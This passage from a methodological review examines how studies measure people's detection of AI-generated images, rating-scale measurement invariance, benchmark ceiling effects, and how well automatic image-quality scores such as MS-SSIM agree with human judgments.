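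In the main phase, 37,568 people judged 450 generated pictures and 149 photographs. They correctly identified 76 percent of the generated pictures and 74 percent of the photographs. Accuracy for single generated pictures ranged from 32 to 99 percent. The 76 percent average does not measure how often people detect typical generated pictures, because the researchers had picked the most convincing ones from over 3,000 and left out any that more than 90 percent of people identified.

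In *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) asked 161 people to say whether each of 32 pictures was made with AI and to rate its realism from 1 to 5. Twenty-four pictures came from Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Firefly, and eight came from a stock image site. People took 39 percent of the generated pictures for human-made ones.

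Accuracy on generated pictures was therefore 61 percent, much lower than the 76 percent in the larger experiment. But accuracy depends partly on which answer people favour when they are unsure. Signal detection theory separates this habit from the ability to tell the pictures apart, which it measures as

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of generated pictures that people called generated, $F$ is the share of real ones they called generated, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

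| | Generated pictures called generated | Real pictures called generated | $d'$ | Accuracy if people favoured neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | 76% | 26% | 1.35 | 75% |
| Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues | 61% | 22% | 1.06 | 70% |

Most of the 15-point difference disappears. The people in the smaller study were only slightly worse at telling the pictures apart, but they were more inclined to answer "human-made".

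If people judged a picture's source purely by how realistic it looked, their realism ratings should separate generated pictures from human-made ones about as well as their guesses about the source do. The published mean ratings are 3.58 for generated pictures and 4.22 for human-made ones. But 3.58 can't be the mean for generated pictures, because visual professionals gave those pictures 3.5 and everyone else gave them 3.3, so the overall mean must be between the two, at about 3.4. Averaging over all 32 pictures in the study gives about 3.6, so 3.58 is probably the mean for the whole set.

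With the lower figure, the two kinds of picture are about 0.7 standard deviations apart in rated realism, compared with a $d'$ of 1.06. Part of the gap comes from the five-point scale, which squeezes high ratings together. The rest suggests that people also judged the source from clues they didn't count as unrealistic, such as glossy skin or a staged look. Realism ratings and detection therefore measure related but slightly different things.

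Detection results depend heavily on which pictures researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged photographs and Midjourney pictures that the study had selected as difficult. Their accuracy was 54 percent, barely above guessing. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that in one earlier study, detection rates fell substantially for pictures from more advanced generators.

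Some questionnaires combine the two measures. *Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) asked reviewers to rate pictures from 1, "Looks like an AI-generated photo", to 5, "Looks like a real photo". The answers are graded guesses about whether a picture is AI-generated. As people learn to recognise a generator's style, its scores on such a question will fall even if its pictures stay the same.

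Detection is a better measure than a rating for claims that generated images deceive people. A rating is more suitable when a picture only has to look natural, as in an advertisement that everyone knows is artificial. A rating is also the only option for a picture of a dragon, because nobody will mistake it for a real photograph.

### Whether an item means the same for every source

Comparing two generators' averages assumes that raters apply each question to both in the same way. This condition is called measurement invariance. Formally, two pictures with the same true quality $\eta$ should have the same chance of each answer $x$, whichever source $g$ they came from:

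$$P(x \mid \eta, g) = P(x \mid \eta)$$

Raters may interpret the item "The image is clear and sharp" differently depending on the kind of image. A rater may judge a photograph by its focus, and mark down a portrait whose background the photographer blurred on purpose. The same rater may judge a stylised render by whether it has clean outlines, which nearly every render does.

Researchers look for this by comparing pictures that score equally on the other questions. If one source still gets higher answers on an item, the item shows differential item functioning. In this invented example, the first column is the mean of the other three quality answers:

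| Other quality answers | "Clear and sharp", photographs | "Clear and sharp", renders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

Renders get 0.6 points more at every level. A regression can test for the same pattern:

$$x = a + bT + cG + dTG$$

$T$ is the mean of the other answers, and $G$ is 1 for renders and 0 for photographs. Here $c$ is 0.6 and $d$ is 0. If $d$ weren't 0, the renders' advantage would change with the quality of the picture. In a four-question average, this 0.6-point advantage would raise the renders' quality score by 0.15, nearly as much as Stable Diffusion's 0.16 lead over photographs in Visual Verity.

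Visual Verity's own answers show a similar pattern. DALL-E 2's pictures and the photographs tie on overall satisfaction at 3.70, yet DALL-E 2 leads by 0.38 on "clear and sharp". Raters may have read the words differently for the two sources, or DALL-E 2's pictures may really have been sharper. Blurring the pictures until software measures the edges in the two sets as equally sharp would help show which is true. If DALL-E 2 still led, different readings of the words would be the more likely cause.

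The regression compares one item with the others, so it can't detect a shift that affects all of them. If raters were more lenient towards renders on every quality question, the items would still look consistent.

#### What resizing does to a question about resolution

With every picture at 299 by 299 pixels, the answers to "The resolution of the image meets my expectations" should differ little. They differ by almost two points:

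| | Photographs | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion | GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution meets expectations | 3.55 | 3.73 | 3.76 | 3.51 | 1.87 |
| Satisfied with overall quality | 3.70 | 3.70 | 3.96 | 3.52 | 1.84 |

The two rows never differ by more than 0.2 points. At this size, raters seem to have treated the resolution question as a second question about overall satisfaction, which makes the quality scale more consistent but narrower than its wording suggests.

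Resizing every picture to the same size also affected the sources differently. The public version of GLIDE makes pictures 256 pixels wide, so resizing enlarged them and softened their edges. DALL-E 3's pictures shrank from 1,024 pixels, which hides small flaws. Many COCO photographs are 640 by 480 pixels. Unless the researchers cropped them first, fitting them into a square made everything in them a quarter narrower relative to its height. The generators' pictures were already square, so this distortion could explain part of the photographs' low quality score. Repeating the ratings with the pictures at their original size and shape would show whether resizing affected the scores.

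#### Different standards for different prompts

An item's meaning can also change with the prompt, sometimes on purpose. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of how well generators show facts about the world, tells raters to judge overall satisfaction according to the task. A factual error can dominate the rating of a picture that depends on specific knowledge, but good presentation can make up for a small error in an open-ended one. This matches how people use pictures, but it means that an average of 3.8 on factual prompts doesn't represent the same standard as 3.8 on open-ended ones. Comparing generators is still fair if they all had the same prompts.

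### When items and prompts run out of room

A question that separated generators in 2024 may not separate better ones. In Liddell and Kruschke's model of ratings, with thresholds of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1, each one-point improvement in the average impression adds less to the average answer than the one before:

| Average impression | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
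| Average answer | 3.00 | 3.93 | 4.62 | 4.93 |

The last improvement is as large as the first but raises the score only a third as much, which is a ceiling effect. Some of the answers in Visual Verity were already crowded near the top of the scale, since 85 percent of raters agreed that DALL-E 3's pictures were clear and sharp. For photorealism, the practical ceiling is 4.06, the score the photographs received.

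The clearest evidence that easy prompts stop working comes from GenEval, a popular benchmark that doesn't use Likert items. It uses object-recognition software to check whether generators follow 553 simple prompts such as "a dining table". In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 annotations by having three people check each picture from eight generators. Some of the pictures were made from prompts that a language model had expanded.

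| | Software's score | Human-judged score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, expanded prompts | 82.1 | 96.7 | 14.6 |

The software agreed well with people when the benchmark was new, but it increasingly marked correct pictures as wrong. On the original prompts, it scored Gemini six points below Qwen-Image, while people rated Gemini slightly higher. The 17.7-point error came from an automatic judge, so it is not evidence about how people answer a questionnaire.

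The human-judged scores are more relevant to rating studies, and they show that people can't rank generators by correctness when nearly every picture is correct. With expanded prompts, the four generators that the paper classes as state-of-the-art scored between 94.8 and 96.7 percent. With 553 prompts, the gap between the best and the worst is only about 1.6 standard errors if the results are treated as independent.

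To leave room for higher scores, Kamath and colleagues wrote harder prompts, such as one for "seven purple flamingos" playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. Each of the 800 new prompts has from three to ten parts, and a picture counts as correct only if every part is. The best generator got 35.8 percent right in the human study. Even a generator that got each part right 84 percent of the time would score only about that, if its mistakes were independent and the prompts were spread evenly over the lengths. The score for separate parts and the score for whole prompts measure different things, so both are worth reporting.

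In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), resolution scores for 18 current generators range only from about 60 to 62, while naturalness ranges from 25 to 50 and text layout from 55 to 85. The resolution scores are as useless for telling the systems apart as scores at a ceiling would be, though they aren't near 100. Generators still have plenty of room to improve on long passages of text, where accuracy scores in *TextCanvasBench* (2026) are in the fifties.

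Some qualities no longer separate generators, and prompts taken from actual use may help find the ones that still do. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, collected over 35,000 prompts from social media posts about OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator. The prompts include tasks that older benchmarks lack, such as translating a product label or making a receipt with a given total, and they separated the best generators from the rest more clearly than those benchmarks did.

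Researchers who reuse an old questionnaire can guard against ceiling effects by reporting the share of top answers for each item and including real photographs as a reference. If 80 percent of raters answer "strongly agree" for each of two generators, a side-by-side comparison or a harder prompt will reveal more about how they differ than another hundred raters would. Changing the prompts makes the new scores hard to compare with earlier ones, so it helps to keep a few old prompts.

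### Human ratings as a yardstick for software

Researchers also use ratings to decide which automatic scores to trust. Aziz and colleagues converted each automatic score to the same range as the ratings and calculated how far apart the two were. They called correlation "unnecessary" because both were now on one scale. For photorealism, MS-SSIM did well enough by this method to be one of their recommended scores:

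| | People's rating | MS-SSIM, rescaled | Error | Error if the score were always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 3.63 | 3.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.30 | 3.82 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| DALL-E 3 | 2.75 | 3.64 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| GLIDE | 2.04 | 3.84 | 1.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | | 0.85 | 0.54 |

MS-SSIM hardly distinguishes the generators, with scores from 3.64 to 3.84, and it ranks GLIDE first, whereas people ranked it last. Giving every generator a 3 would produce a smaller average error than MS-SSIM or any of the other four automatic scores that Aziz and colleagues tested for photorealism.

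The error also depends on an arbitrary conversion. The rescaled values fit the formula $3.5 + 2.5 \times \text{raw score}$, which isn't the method the paper describes. Its published categories would place these raw scores, which run from 0.06 to 0.14, in the neutral range. Using the categories for SSIM, the single-size version of the measure, gives rescaled scores between 2.6 and 2.9 and cuts the average error to 0.54. GLIDE would still come first, because changing the scale can't correct the order.

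The low raw scores suggest a more basic problem. MS-SSIM compares two pictures position by position, so identical pictures score 1. A generator is given only a caption, such as "two dogs on a beach", which doesn't specify where the dogs stood in the original photograph. Its picture can therefore be photorealistic and still score near 0. MS-SSIM is useful for measuring how closely a compressed picture matches the original, which is a different construct from photorealism.

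The researchers' own measure, the Neural Feature Similarity Score, has a similar flaw. They report that it outperformed all the existing measures for image quality. Its formula is

$$\text{NFSS} = \alpha \cdot \text{MS-SSIM} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot D + 0.1 \cdot H$$

where $D$ is the distance between two pictures' features in a neural network, $H$ is the similarity of their colours and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first and last terms rise when the pictures are alike, but $D$ rises when they differ, so a high total has no clear meaning. The published categories treat high values as good. The rescaled scores in the results do the reverse, fitting roughly $5 - 5 \times \text{raw score}$. This turns GLIDE's raw score of 0.39, the highest, into the lowest rescaled one. Without the reversal, the new measure would also rank GLIDE first.

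A fair test would check whether the automatic score ranks pictures in the same order as people do, and would use more than four generators. Four generators can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a score that ranked them at random would have a 4 percent chance of matching people's ranking exactly. Visual Verity's 80 generated pictures would have allowed a much better test. Zhaoqianqian and colleagues compared rankings of nine generators and repeatedly resampled the 50 prompts in each language to see how much the human ranking depended on the choice of prompts. They note that this does not account for the choice of generators.

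An automatic score can also miss the quality under study even if it seems reliable in general. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested whether generators take comparisons literally, for example by drawing real velvet when a sentence describes a voice like velvet. An object detector found large differences among five generators, but CLIPScore and PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between pictures, varied little. Human judges also tended to give lower relevance scores to the generators that drew the literal object more often. A single human score for "alignment" might have hidden this, because a picture can show every object named in a sentence and still miss the sentence's meaning.

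Even close agreement between software and people can be misleading if the software has learned their biases. *Guidance Matters* (2026) changed the colour saturation of 20 real COCO photographs and scored the results with measures trained on human preferences. Most of the photographs scored higher with stronger colours. Visual Verity's question about "vibrant and lifelike" colours may also favour saturated pictures. If so, such a measure could closely match the colour ratings while both overrated the most saturated pictures.
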